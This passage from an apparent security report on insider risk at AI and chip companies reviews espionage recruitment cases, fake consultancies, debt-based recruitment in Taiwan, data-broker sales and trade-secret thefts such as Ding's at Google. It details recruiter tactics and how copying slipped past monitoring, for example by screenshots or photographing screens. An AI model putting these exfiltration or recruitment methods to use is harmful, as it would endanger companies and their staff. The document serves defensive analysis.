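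Yeo found the third man, who worked at the State Department, through the networking site. He was unhappy at work, had financial troubles and worried about his approaching retirement. He accepted $1,000 or $2,000 to write a report on a serving member of the US cabinet. Afterwards he feared that he would lose his pension if his employer found out. Yeo could have used that fear to pressure him, although the statement doesn't suggest that Yeo did.

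A handler eventually offered Yeo more money if he could recruit the Army officer as a permanent source of classified information. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask the officer and reveal his own work for China, but the authorities stopped Yeo at the airport and arrested him before he could ask.

Yeo chose people for their jobs and learned about their money troubles when they told him. A credit check might have found them if they had led to missed payments, and a colleague or manager who got on well with these men might also have heard about them.

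### Kevin Mallory and Korbein Schultz

In February 2017, Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who spoke fluent Mandarin, answered a LinkedIn message from Michael Yang, who posed as a think-tank representative. The FBI says Yang was a Chinese intelligence officer. Mallory had not held a steady job since 2012. Dilanian (2019), in *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer*, reports from court records that on 17 January 2017 Mallory was $12,205.32 behind on his mortgage. He also owed more than $200,000 on a credit line secured against his home, and Dilanian puts his total debt at $230,000.

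Mallory travelled to Shanghai in March and April to meet Yang, who gave him a phone for secret messages. "My object is to be paid for," Mallory wrote to him. He received $25,000, enough to clear his mortgage arrears twice but only about a ninth of what he owed in total. Former colleagues he pressed for information grew suspicious and told the CIA. Customs officers then stopped him at Chicago's airport and found the phone and $16,000 in cash.

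A jury convicted Mallory in 2018. The judge set aside the counts of delivering secrets and attempting to deliver them, because prosecutors had brought those two charges in the wrong place. He received 20 years in prison for conspiracy, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

Mallory was in debt before he was contacted, so the case fits the financial need explanation well. But he also lacked steady work, which Yang could have seen far more easily than the mortgage, and neither source reports that Yang knew about the debts when he first wrote to Mallory. Dilanian reports that Mallory lost his clearance because he had improperly disclosed classified information, while the Justice Department says only that it ended when he left government service in 2012. If Dilanian is right, that disclosure was a more direct warning than anything in Mallory's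 finances.

Korbein Schultz was an Army intelligence analyst. A person posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work platform shortly after he received a top secret clearance, according to the Justice Department's announcement of his sentence. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) follows the next few weeks almost day by day:

- 25 June 2022: the client asks what the war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan.
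- 6 July: Schultz sends a draft, and the client pays $200.
- 12 July: the client asks for documents that are not public, and says that public material will earn less.
- 27 July: the client offers more for "internal-only" material, and more for anything classified.
- 2 August: the client wants documents that nobody can find on the internet, preferably classified.
- 8 August: the client pays about $1,768.

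The first request for non-public documents came six days after the first payment, and the offer of more money for classified documents came three weeks after that payment. A lender might not have reported even one missed loan payment by then, so even continuous credit checks would have been too slow to catch a money problem that began when the recruiter first made contact.

By October 2023, Schultz had taken about 14 payments worth roughly $42,000. The indictment gives dates for 13 of them, totaling $39,379, so the overall figure is plausible. He had sent at least 92 sensitive documents, for an average of about $460 each. He pleaded guilty in August 2024 and was sentenced to seven years.

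The indictment does not allege that Schultz was in debt. The closest it comes is his reply to an offer of more money: "I need to get my other BMW back!" He could have fallen behind on the payments and lost the car, or he could have sold it. A credit check would probably have shown a repossession but not a sale. He also told the client that he wished he could be Jason Bourne, the spy in the films, and thought about moving to Hong Kong to work for the firm in person, so he may have enjoyed the role as well as the money.

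When Schultz signed a memorandum in about February 2023 acknowledging that he had to report any suspicious approach within 24 hours, he had already taken more than $20,000 from the client. Reporting rules are more likely to help before the first payment than after it, because an employee who reports late also has to confess to taking the money. Schultz tried to recruit a friend, a fellow analyst with better access. An early report from either of them could have ended the scheme.

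The financial circumstances of these five recruits differed.

| Recruit | First contact | Money trouble on record | Known pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force civilian | Yeo found him on a networking site | Told Yeo he had financial troubles | Not stated |
| Army officer | Answered Yeo's job advert | None mentioned | $2,000 or more |
| State Department employee | Yeo found him on a networking site | Told Yeo he had financial troubles | $1,000 or $2,000 |
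| Mallory | LinkedIn message | Mortgage arrears, $230,000 of debt | $25,000 |
| Schultz | Freelance work platform | None alleged | About $42,000 |

Three of the five recruits had money trouble, a high share if only a tenth to a fifth of comparable staff do. But five people is a very small sample, and prosecutors chose which recruits to describe for their own reasons. The "financial troubles" two men confided to Yeo may also have been much milder than the defaults and repossessions Thompson counted.

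### Fake firms and laid-off officials

The US government began mass layoffs in early 2025. On 6 February, Craigslist's Washington jobs board carried an advert headed "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". It linked to Wavemax Innov, supposedly a research organisation in Singapore, whose website was partly copied from a New Jersey roofing company's. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FDD Uncovers Likely Chinese Intelligence Operation Targeting Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees* (2025) traced Wavemax and three other fake firms to people associated with Smiao Intelligence, an apparently real internet company in China. All five companies' websites had shared a server that hosted no others.

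The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *FDD Uncovers Likely Chinese Intelligence Operation* (2025) described a second network that September. The foundation is a Washington think tank. One of the network's firms, Foresight and Strategy, advertised for a remote policy analyst at upwards of $8,500 a month, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). The firm's website listed its chief executive as "John Doe". The network's sites dated from 2021 and 2022, so the operation began before the layoffs, which gave the operators new people to target.

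Several of these firms were easy to expose because they appeared in no company register or used stolen photographs. But RiverMerge Strategies, a firm in the first network, was registered in Colorado. Staff who receive an offer should therefore not treat registration as proof that a firm is real. They would learn more by calling a known client or asking their own security team to check the firm.

Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* reports that by early 2026 Lesser, who led the foundation's research, had found more than 100 websites in a wider network that used similar tactics. Nextgov/FCW also learned that, weeks before American forces captured Venezuela's president, one of the earlier fake firms had contacted a former senior State Department official and offered payment for an analysis of US plans for the country. "They knew their target well here," the official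 said.

Nextgov/FCW counted at least five cases in 2025 in which the Justice Department charged current or former government personnel with passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, compared with typically one or two similar cases in each of the previous three years. In nearly all of the 2025 cases, the first contact was online. The increase does not show that the layoffs led to more spying, because many of the alleged crimes began in 2024 or earlier and prosecutors may have become more active. One of the cases also sounds like that of Schultz, whom a grand jury indicted in March 2024, before the year counted.

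On 10 June 2026, a week after the Five Eyes bulletin, US authorities seized the web addresses of 13 more fake consultancies. According to the Justice Department, the people behind them had been creating such sites since November 2023. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the firms look genuine, and advertised on platforms including Upwork and Wellfound. They deny that any foreign government was involved.

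China also rejects the accusations and has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). That denial is hard to reconcile with Yeo's sworn admissions or the evidence that convinced Mallory's jury. Beijing's link to the websites is less certain. Shared servers and Chinese email providers are good evidence that one group in China ran a set of fake firms, but they can't show who gave the orders.

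### Approaches to AI staff

There seems to be no public case of an AI company employee giving weights or other secrets to a fake consultancy. The evidence that these networks have looked for AI staff is thin. Dustrategy, a fake headhunter in the Smiao network, displayed a "case study" about an AI researcher until March 2025, and the foundation inferred that Dustrategy wanted to recruit people with that background. Lesser's statement in The Japan Times (2025) that the fake firms targeted "former government employees and AI researchers" comes from the same investigation, so it is not independent evidence. Yeo's handlers wanted information about AI in general, but no AI company appears in the statement of facts.

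Before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that states or competitors could put pressure on its staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). A share prospectus has to disclose risks that may never materialise, but Anthropic says the false applications have already happened.

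Recruiters may also start elsewhere. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, said an approach to an executive could begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) lists the signs O'Neill looks for, including a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep secrets. The same signs would apply to a researcher with a new investor friend. TechSpot quotes James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting saying he was getting an "enormous number" of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women, but that is one person's experience.

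Some approaches to people in the AI field have been hacking attempts. In 2024, a suspected China-based group posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI staff, but the company's filters blocked the emails (Fortune, 2024). DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, describes hackers who impersonated prominent people in messages to US policy researchers and then tried to steal access to the researchers' cloud accounts. The senders wanted logins, so these incidents are not evidence that anyone tried to recruit AI staff, but they show that a message from a known name in the field may not be genuine.

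An AI engineer would probably receive a different version of the offer Schultz got. The recruiter might first ask for a paper on trends in AI chips, then one on how large companies organise their training runs, and then one on the engineer's own employer. This method works better for obtaining know-how than model weights, because copying weights is a more obvious crime than answering one more question. However, the recruiter could use a few confidential answers as leverage to demand more.

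### What the counts can't show

Governments have reported online approaches to thousands of people. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, German intelligence said in 2017 that China had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans, and French intelligence said in 2019 that Chinese operatives had tried to contact more than 4,000 French citizens. The British estimate in 2023 was more than 20,000 people. Some of these contacts may have been only requests to connect, and none of the figures measure how many people replied, wrote a report or gave away a secret.

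Dividing the number of prosecutions by these figures would not give a success rate, because the prosecutions come from different countries and years and leave out everyone investigators missed. Military investigators may have better figures, but *Covert Connections*, an article in a US Air Force journal, withholds for security reasons the number of suspicious LinkedIn offers under investigation. Lesser believes the tactics are "getting through to people" but says he does not know how many.

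At least one of the roughly 400 people who answered Yeo's advert, the Army officer, went on to write a paid report, which gives a rough minimum of 0.25%. The real share could be much higher, because the statement describes only some of Yeo's recruits. The figure also covers only people who had already applied for a job, and agreeing to write an unclassified report is very different from handing over secrets.

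The foundation argues that the Foresight network had probably produced some return because it was still running after more than three years. This is weak evidence, because fake websites and job adverts cost so little that an intelligence service could keep them going for years in the hope of one good recruit. The method could still harm an AI company even if it rarely succeeds, since one recruit with the right access might be enough.

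### Job loss is easier to see than debt

A recruiter can see online that somebody has lost a job or is open to offers. Unless the recruiter buys data or has help from a lender, debt usually emerges later, in conversation. The earlier formula for the targeting explanation treated an approach as a single step, but Yeo's case suggests that it should have two, a first contact and a decision to pursue the person:

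P(recruited | debt) = P(contacted | debt) × P(pursued | contacted, debt) × P(agrees | pursued, debt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that recruiters contact people with and without debts equally often because they can't tell them apart. They then pursue 20% of the debtors they contacted and 10% of the others. Of those they pursue, 15% of the debtors and 10% of the others agree. This means 3% of the contacted debtors and 1% of the others become recruits, so debtors are three times as likely to be recruited even though nobody looked up their debts beforehand. The example shows why keeping credit records private would not be enough to prevent targeting. Staff also need to recognise when a new contact starts asking about their money.

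People without work are more likely to fall behind on their bills and more likely to answer job adverts, so debtors may encounter fake recruiters more often even when the recruiters know nothing about their debts. People who need extra income also have more reason to respond to a posted advert. These applicants are recruits rather than volunteers, even though they made contact first, because they thought they were applying for an ordinary job.

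The staff most exposed to recruitment are probably those who are looking for work but still have access to model weights. A contractor whose placement ends next month, for example, may have that access, an uncertain income and a public profile that shows both their current job and that they are looking for another.

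## How recruiters find and exploit debt

Dickson Yeo learned about his recruits' money troubles once they had begun to confide in him. According to officials in Taiwan, people who recruit Taiwanese soldiers for China often learn of such troubles at the start, because they pose as lenders. A soldier who answers a loan advert reveals that he needs money before anyone mentions secrets.

### Taiwan's moneylenders

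In January 2025, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, reported that soldiers in financial difficulty may be offered loans through online platforms or underground banks. In return, they pass on secrets, sign a pledge of loyalty to China or recruit others (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's NSB releases report on Chinese infiltration tactics*, 2025).

In FTV News' *CCP's infiltration of Taiwan's military broadens to include rank-and-file soldiers* (2026), a retired officer described how recruiters use loans to approach people on the street near Taiwan's largest naval base. Someone with a questionnaire asks passers-by about their job and rank and mentions small loans, and people who need money call later. When a borrower can't pay, the lender offers to waive that period's interest in exchange for photographs of a manual. Su Tzu-yun, a researcher at a state-run defence institute,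 told the Taipei Times (2025) that even trivial material can later be used for blackmail, so the borrower may be at risk even if he believes the manual isn't secret. Su also said that lenders working for Chinese intelligence ask their contacts to name other people who need money and might know something useful.

One such lender, a man surnamed Huang, allegedly worked under a Chinese intelligence officer from 2019 and used online adverts to find officers short of cash. Taiwan News reports that he lent money to an Air Force captain and two sergeants, one of them stationed at a radar facility, and that they leaked details of Taiwan's main annual military exercise. Investigators said Chinese intelligence also threatens to report borrowers' debts to their units. That threat works only if soldiers expect their superiors to punish them for being in debt, much as Thomas Cavanagh feared his security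 review.

A loan advert targets people in debt almost automatically, without the lender checking anyone's credit record. To take invented numbers, if a tenth of soldiers are in financial difficulty and 5% of them answer the advert, compared with 0.5% of other soldiers, just over half of those who reply will be in difficulty. In the earlier formula, debt then raises the chance of being contacted as well as the chances of being pursued and agreeing. Targeting therefore probably explains part of the link between debt and spying in Taiwan, whatever its role elsewhere.

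The next table gives the sums in several recent cases. All are allegations from indictments.

| People charged | Role of money trouble | Alleged payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve captain, a budget and finance officer | Had shown interest in loans online | NT$150,000 (about $4,800) |
| Former sergeant and a serving officer | The former sergeant was in debt | About $2,500 |
| Military police sergeant | Was looking for loans online | Nearly NT$600,000 (about $19,000) |
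| Six current and former military personnel, paid through a TV anchor | None mentioned | NT$70,000 to NT$1.74 million each ($2,200 to $55,000) |

The military police sergeant, surnamed Chiang, is the fullest example. *Soldier indicted for leaking military secrets to China-linked group* (Chang and Kao, 2026) reports that he met a Chinese national while seeking loans online. From 2022 the man asked him for confidential information and promised regular payments and help with his debts. Chiang received NT$200,000 after recording videos in which he supported unification with China and pledged not to resist in a war. In 2024 he allegedly downloaded nearly 100 files.

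He left the military in January 2025, still short of money, and allegedly agreed to re-enlist so he could collect more. He rejoined that June. In the prosecutors' account, he began as the group's recruit and returned as something close to a planted insider. The payments had not solved his money problems, so the group could still exploit them after three years.

In the case of the former sergeant, surnamed Chen, one person was in debt and another had access. Chen had left the army in 2013 and was in financial difficulty when he met a Chinese operative through a friend in 2023, according to Focus Taiwan. He then approached an old comrade who was training to become an officer and had classified course materials. Ma and Hiciano report in *Two Military Personnel Charged With Spying in Return for Crypto* that the comrade refused at first and later gave in. Neither account mentions the comrade having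 debts, so a check of his finances might have found nothing. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a former employee who has run out of money and still knows who has access to the weights.

Taiwan's military examines people's finances before it grants them access to classified information and vets them again every three years, according to the Taipei Times. Underground lenders are unlikely to report their loans to a credit bureau, so a soldier could owe them a great deal and still have a clean credit record.

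### What Taiwan's prosecution figures show

The bureau counted 16 people prosecuted for spying for China in 2021 and 64 in 2024. There were 10 prosecutions in 2022 and, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan Reports 'Significant Rise' in Suspected Chinese Espionage* (2025), 48 in 2023. The Taipei Times reported that the total since 2020 had reached 159 by spring 2025. Of those, 95 were serving or retired military personnel: 46 commissioned officers, 27 non-commissioned officers and 22 ordinary soldiers.

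The bureau has not published the rate of debt among soldiers who never spied, and none of these totals includes a count of the accused who were in debt, so the Taiwanese figures, like the American case files, can't be used to calculate an odds ratio. More prosecutions may also reflect better detection. One prosecution can add many names to the totals, and the Taipei Times (2025) mentions a ring of 23 people that investigators broke up in 2024.

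Taiwan catches many recruiters because soldiers refuse their offers and report them. Its defence ministry said in 2025 that 87.5% of the Chinese agents caught had been reported by service members they had tried to lure. In a 2024 case from Yilan, a county in the north-east, a woman surnamed Lee allegedly tried to recruit serving and former soldiers under the guise of providing loans. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) said that soldiers and security agencies had reported her between October 2023 and March 2024. Local prosecutors indicted her on criminal charges in October 2024, while the alleged national security offences went to a separate office for investigation. In January 2024, the ministry announced that reports from servicemen and others had exposed another suspected network run through an underground loan house.

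Approaches that nobody reports rarely become cases, so the 87.5% does not show that most soldiers who receive an offer report it. But the military must now hold reports from many people who refused, and it could compare their debts with those of the people who agreed. This would begin to separate whether recruiters target people in debt from whether debt leads people to agree. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

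The role of debt can be uncertain even in a well-documented case, such as the April 2026 indictment in Ciaotou, a district of Kaohsiung. Prosecutors charged nine current and former military personnel and a civilian surnamed Chen, who had let a group overseas use his bank account. Hung and Lo (2026), in *Active, former military officers indicted for leaking intelligence to China*, report that Chen received NT$3,000 (about $95) a month, that the account paid out both bribes and loans, and that the group later coerced borrowers into making videos "switching allegiance" to China. The English statement by the Ciaotou District Prosecutors Office (2026) mentions payments for videos and secrets but no loans. Whether the group made loans matters because loans, unlike bribes, mostly attract people who are short of money.

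The same office's indictment of a television anchor three weeks later also alleges bribes without mentioning debt. The prosecutors say the anchor passed money to 11 people, and TVBS reports that the largest bribe was NT$1.74 million, almost three times what the indebted Chiang allegedly received. Recruiters in Taiwan use debt often enough that officials repeatedly warn about it, but they also recruit people without using debt.

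### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has recruited Israelis mostly through messaging apps, paying much less attention to whether they have access to anything. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, counted 120 Iranian spying incidents that it stopped in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Prosecutors charged 25 people that year, including foreigners living in Israel. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* puts the total charged since October 2023 at 60 or more. On 6 December 2026, the authorities announced the arrests of six more people, all in their twenties and one of them a soldier.

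A handler typically makes contact on Telegram or a similar app under an alias and offers quick money. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, drawing on research by the Dor Moriah Analytical Center, gives a rough scale of pay:

| Task | Payment |
|---|---|
| Spraying graffiti or photographing public places | $50 to $200 |
| Arson, or watching shopping centres and hospitals | $200 to $1,000 |
| Photographing military sites or recruiting others | $1,000 to $5,000 |
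| Preparing an assassination | $60,000 to $200,000, promised |

Few recruits get far up this scale. In nearly all cases the pay was a few hundred dollars at most, according to New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*. The first tasks can be as odd as buying a packet of cigarettes and photographing it. This has no intelligence value, but the handler learns who will follow instructions for money.

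The Shin Bet says that most of the Jewish Israelis who spied for Iran did so for money, but that does not show they were in debt. The published accounts give almost no figures for what recruits owed or earned, and some suspects were as young as 13, too young to have a credit record. Moti Maman, a 72-year-old whose arrest in September 2024 was the first of these cases to draw wide attention, described a temptation that people can feel without being in debt. He told his interrogators that he did not know what he would have done if the Iranians had brought him a million dollars. "We are only human," he said, in Crissy's *Iran's Israeli spy network* (2026).

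Another reason for caution is that most of the cases still had no verdict in October 2026, as Shalev (2026) reported on the Israeli news site Mako. Many recruits also had no special access, so they were not insiders, although the suspects include soldiers and two reservists accused of passing on information about the Iron Dome missile defence system. For an AI company, the Israeli cases are useful mainly as evidence of how easily a foreign service can approach large numbers of people. Like the moneylender, a handler who sends thousands of messages can wait for interested people to come forward, without first finding out who is in debt.

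### Financial data that anyone can buy

A recruiter who wants to choose people by their finances can buy data from brokers, companies that collect personal details from many sources and resell them. In *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton, Klein and colleagues at Duke University tested how easy this is. They searched hundreds of brokers' websites for terms such as "military", then approached brokers as buyers, first from a US web domain and then from one ending in .asia.

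Researchers bought records on named service members for as little as 12 cents each. Brokers offered details including marital status, net worth, credit rating, health and religion. They checked buyers inconsistently, and the researchers were able to buy using a .asia address. At 12 cents each, records on 500 people would cost $60, although a broker might insist on a larger order. Brokers also add details to customers' own lists of names, and a recruiter could compile such a list from AI engineers' public profiles.

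Data brokers have long sold lists of people with particular weaknesses. In *Bilking the Elderly, With a Corporate Assist* (2007), Duhigg of the New York Times found a broker offering the names of 500,000 gamblers over 55 for 8.5 cents each. US Senate staff found in 2013 that brokers sorted households into groups with names such as "Credit Crunched: City Families" and "Rural and Barely Making It". Many of these labels are estimates based on things like age and neighbourhood, so although they may be accurate enough for selling payday loans, they would often be wrong about a particular engineer.

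Advertisers use similar labels, called segments, to decide who sees an advert. Keegan and Eastwood of The Markup (2023) analysed a file from the advertising platform Xandr that listed more than 650,000 segments. An advertiser pays to reach the people in a segment and normally learns who they are only if they respond. A fake lender could therefore pay to show its advert to people whom a broker has labelled as short of money.

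Advertising can also leak data about people who never respond to adverts. When a web page or app has space for an advert, it may send details about the user to many companies so that they can bid for the space, and the losing bidders receive the details too. Ryan and Christl (2023) found in *America's Hidden Security Crisis*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, that this system exposes data about US defence personnel, including signs of financial problems.

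Full credit reports are harder to get, because US law restricts them to purposes such as lending and hiring. But loan applicants usually tell the lender where they work, what they earn and what they owe. A recruiter posing as a lender can therefore get more accurate information than a broker sells, without paying for it.

### US limits on sales to adversaries

Two federal measures restrict sales of such data to foreign adversaries. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars brokers from supplying sensitive data on Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The act counts income, bank balances and membership of the armed forces as sensitive, but it is less clear whether a marketing label such as "credit crunched" would qualify.

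A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 explicitly covers debts and credit reports, but it applies to personal financial data only when sales involve more than 10,000 Americans within a year. The threshold doesn't apply to data marketed as being about government personnel, but that exception doesn't cover staff at a private AI company. A list of 500 engineers and their debts would fall below the limit, leaving only the 2024 act to prevent its sale.

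Both measures also depend on the broker knowing who the customer really is. The rule requires sellers to contractually bar other foreign customers from passing the data on to countries of concern, but a front company can sign such a contract with no intention of keeping it. RiverMerge Strategies, the fake consultancy registered in Colorado, might have looked to a broker like an ordinary domestic customer.

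The Duke purchases show only that a foreign buyer could get the data, not that any intelligence service has done so. There seems to be no public case in which a service chose a recruit from a broker's list of debtors. The closest case is that of Lee Neng-chien, a former television producer in Taiwan who was indicted in April 2026. According to the Taipei Times (2026), one of his associates bought a file of personal data on 50 military personnel over WeChat for NT$5,000, or about $3 a person. Lee offered it to a Chinese military source for 5,000 yuan, more than four times as much, and the source turned it down as too expensive.

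That case shows that there is a market for data on soldiers and that a contact knew what the data was worth, but the reported contents of the file don't include debts. Lee also set up a Telegram group to recruit serving soldiers, with appeals about protecting Taiwan and deepening its cooperation with the United States, but nobody responded.

Intelligence services can steal financial data as well as buy it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including forms on which applicants list their debts. Limits on data sales would not have prevented this theft. An AI company that collects its employees' financial records for screening would create a smaller target of the same kind.

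### Criminals who pay insiders

Criminals have less need to build long relationships with staff, and some simply offer them money. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer records, which the criminals used to impersonate the company and trick customers into sending them funds. The breach affected 69,461 people. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

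Some of the agents worked in India for an outsourcing firm, TaskUs. In a lawsuit, customers allege that one employee photographed account records for $200 a picture and had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. Fortune put agents' pay there at roughly $500 to $700 a month, so one picture would have brought in about a third of a month's wages. The allegations need some caution, because 10,000 pictures at that price would have cost the criminals $2 million, and they may not have paid for every record. But even a few days of photographs could have earned her more than a year's salary.

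Recruiters can pay an insider little compared with what they steal. In July 2025, police in São Paulo arrested a technician at C&M Software, which connects Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment system. Police said he had sold his login to thieves and then run commands for them, for a total of 15,000 reais (about $2,800). The thieves took at least 541 million reais from one C&M client, about 36,000 times what they had paid him.

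Better-paid staff receive larger offers. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an employee who shared pictures of his screen with outsiders. Hackers claimed they had agreed to pay him $25,000. Two months earlier, Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter with no special access to the broadcaster's systems, described an offer from someone who claimed to represent the ransomware gang Medusa. The gang would use his laptop to break into the BBC and give him 15% of any ransom, an offer later raised to 25%. When he stalled, the hackers bombarded his phone with login requests, perhaps hoping he would approve one by mistake.

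The public accounts of these four cases don't mention any debts among the insiders, and Tidy's recruiters appear to have chosen him because of where he worked. Low pay is a more obvious factor than debt in the Coinbase case. When a company outsources work to people earning a few hundred dollars a month, those who pass a credit check could still be tempted by an offer worth a year's wages.

A well-paid engineer who would refuse a small bribe might still accept a larger one. The Coinbase criminals had no reason to offer more than small bribes, because support agents already had the records they wanted. Someone seeking the weights of a model that cost nearly $200 million to train could offer an engineer $10 million, about a twentieth of the training cost.

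## Theft and insider cases at AI and chip companies

There seems to be no public case of anyone paying an employee for a frontier model's weights. The closest cases are thefts of chip designs, source code and manufacturing data, and in most of them the employee was drawn by a better job or a new business rather than a bribe. The table gives the latest reported legal status of each case as of December 2026.

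| People | What they took | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | About 14,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Seven convictions for trade-secret theft stand; he is appealing |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Allegedly the company's entire source code | Temporary court order in 2025; no reported verdict or criminal charge |
| Jimmy Fraiture, xAI | Allegedly source code | No reported finding against him |
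| Chen Li-ming and three TSMC engineers | Photographs of data on 2-nanometre chips and the next generation | Convictions final |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | Files on self-driving cars | Convicted in 2020, pardoned in 2021 |

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains its models. His job gave him legitimate access to internal documents on Google's own AI chips and on the networking that lets thousands of chips work as one machine.

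His theft grew out of an ordinary job search, according to The Wire China. In August 2020 he began messaging a recruiter in China. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six companies without much success, and one thought he had too little experience in chip research. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu Lianzhi, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. That month he converted 129 files of notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google account. By July he had uploaded nearly 600.

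The start-up offered him the job in June at a base salary of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, or about $170,000 a year. That is not remarkable for an engineer in Silicon Valley, so the title and the chance to build a company may have mattered more. After several investors turned Rongshu down, he left in April 2023 and founded his own firm. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, took a 7% stake in the new firm, for which its standard price was $300,000.

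Google had a chance to stop Ding in early December 2023, when its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. He told an investigator that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, while an intern swiped his badge at the office in California. Google discovered the start-up about three weeks later, when an outsider reported that Ding had pitched it on stage in Beijing. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly back to China on a one-way ticket.

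Google's monitoring software had missed most of the copying, partly because Ding pasted text into a notes app, which removed the labels the software checked for. A limit on how much data each employee can take out might not have caught him either. His uploads included 4,374 screenshots, which at an assumed one megabyte each would total about 4.4 gigabytes over roughly a year, well within RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month. Such a quota does little to protect documents about how to build models.

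In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

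On 1 September, the judge sentenced the former Google engineer to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions do not restore the espionage convictions.

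Ding's lawyers said that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. The Wire China's account mentions no debts. He had bought a townhouse in 2018 and had a young child, but nothing suggests that he had fallen behind on his expenses. Prosecutors told the jury that he wanted more from his career.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

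Xuechen Li was one of the first engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he helped train its Grok models. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he stole trade secrets to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). No court has yet ruled on the allegations at trial.

xAI let Li sell about $7 million of his shares on 23 and 25 July 2025. He had worked there for 17 months, so the sales came to roughly $410,000 for each month. On 25 July, xAI alleges, he copied its secrets to his own devices. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs, and says that Li then confessed in a handwritten note with his criminal lawyer present. If the dates are right, the company took 17 days to notice. A thief with model weights could have passed them to any number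 of people by then.

The court issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information was deleted. The judge found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a trial does.

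OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. The FBI had already searched Li's home, car and hotel room as part of a criminal investigation, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a history of the dispute by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged Li and others to bring secrets with them. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. One was Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, who allegedly copied source code to his own device. OpenAI's answer was that he had deleted the material before he started work there.

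The judge dismissed that suit for good on 15 June 2026. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She did not decide whether Li stole the code.

The reports of the case mention no debts, and someone who has just received $7 million is unlikely to be desperate for money. But shares that an employee cannot yet sell are a reason to stay and follow the rules, so selling a large part of his may have left Li with less reason to do either. This is a single unproven case, but it suggests that a company worried about theft might watch employees as closely in the weeks after a share sale as it does when they miss loan payments.

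### The TSMC engineers

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, lost data on its 2-nanometre process to an equipment supplier, Tokyo Electron. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC to work in marketing at Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From August 2023, he persuaded former colleagues to show him confidential files.

The methods were simple, according to Domino Theory. Wu Ping-chun opened a file on his work laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screen with his phone. Ko Yi-ping did the same from a private home, using remote access. A third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter a database and sent pictures of what he found, including material on the generation of chips after 2-nanometre. Because they used photographs, nobody needed to send a file out of TSMC's network, which software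 might have detected.

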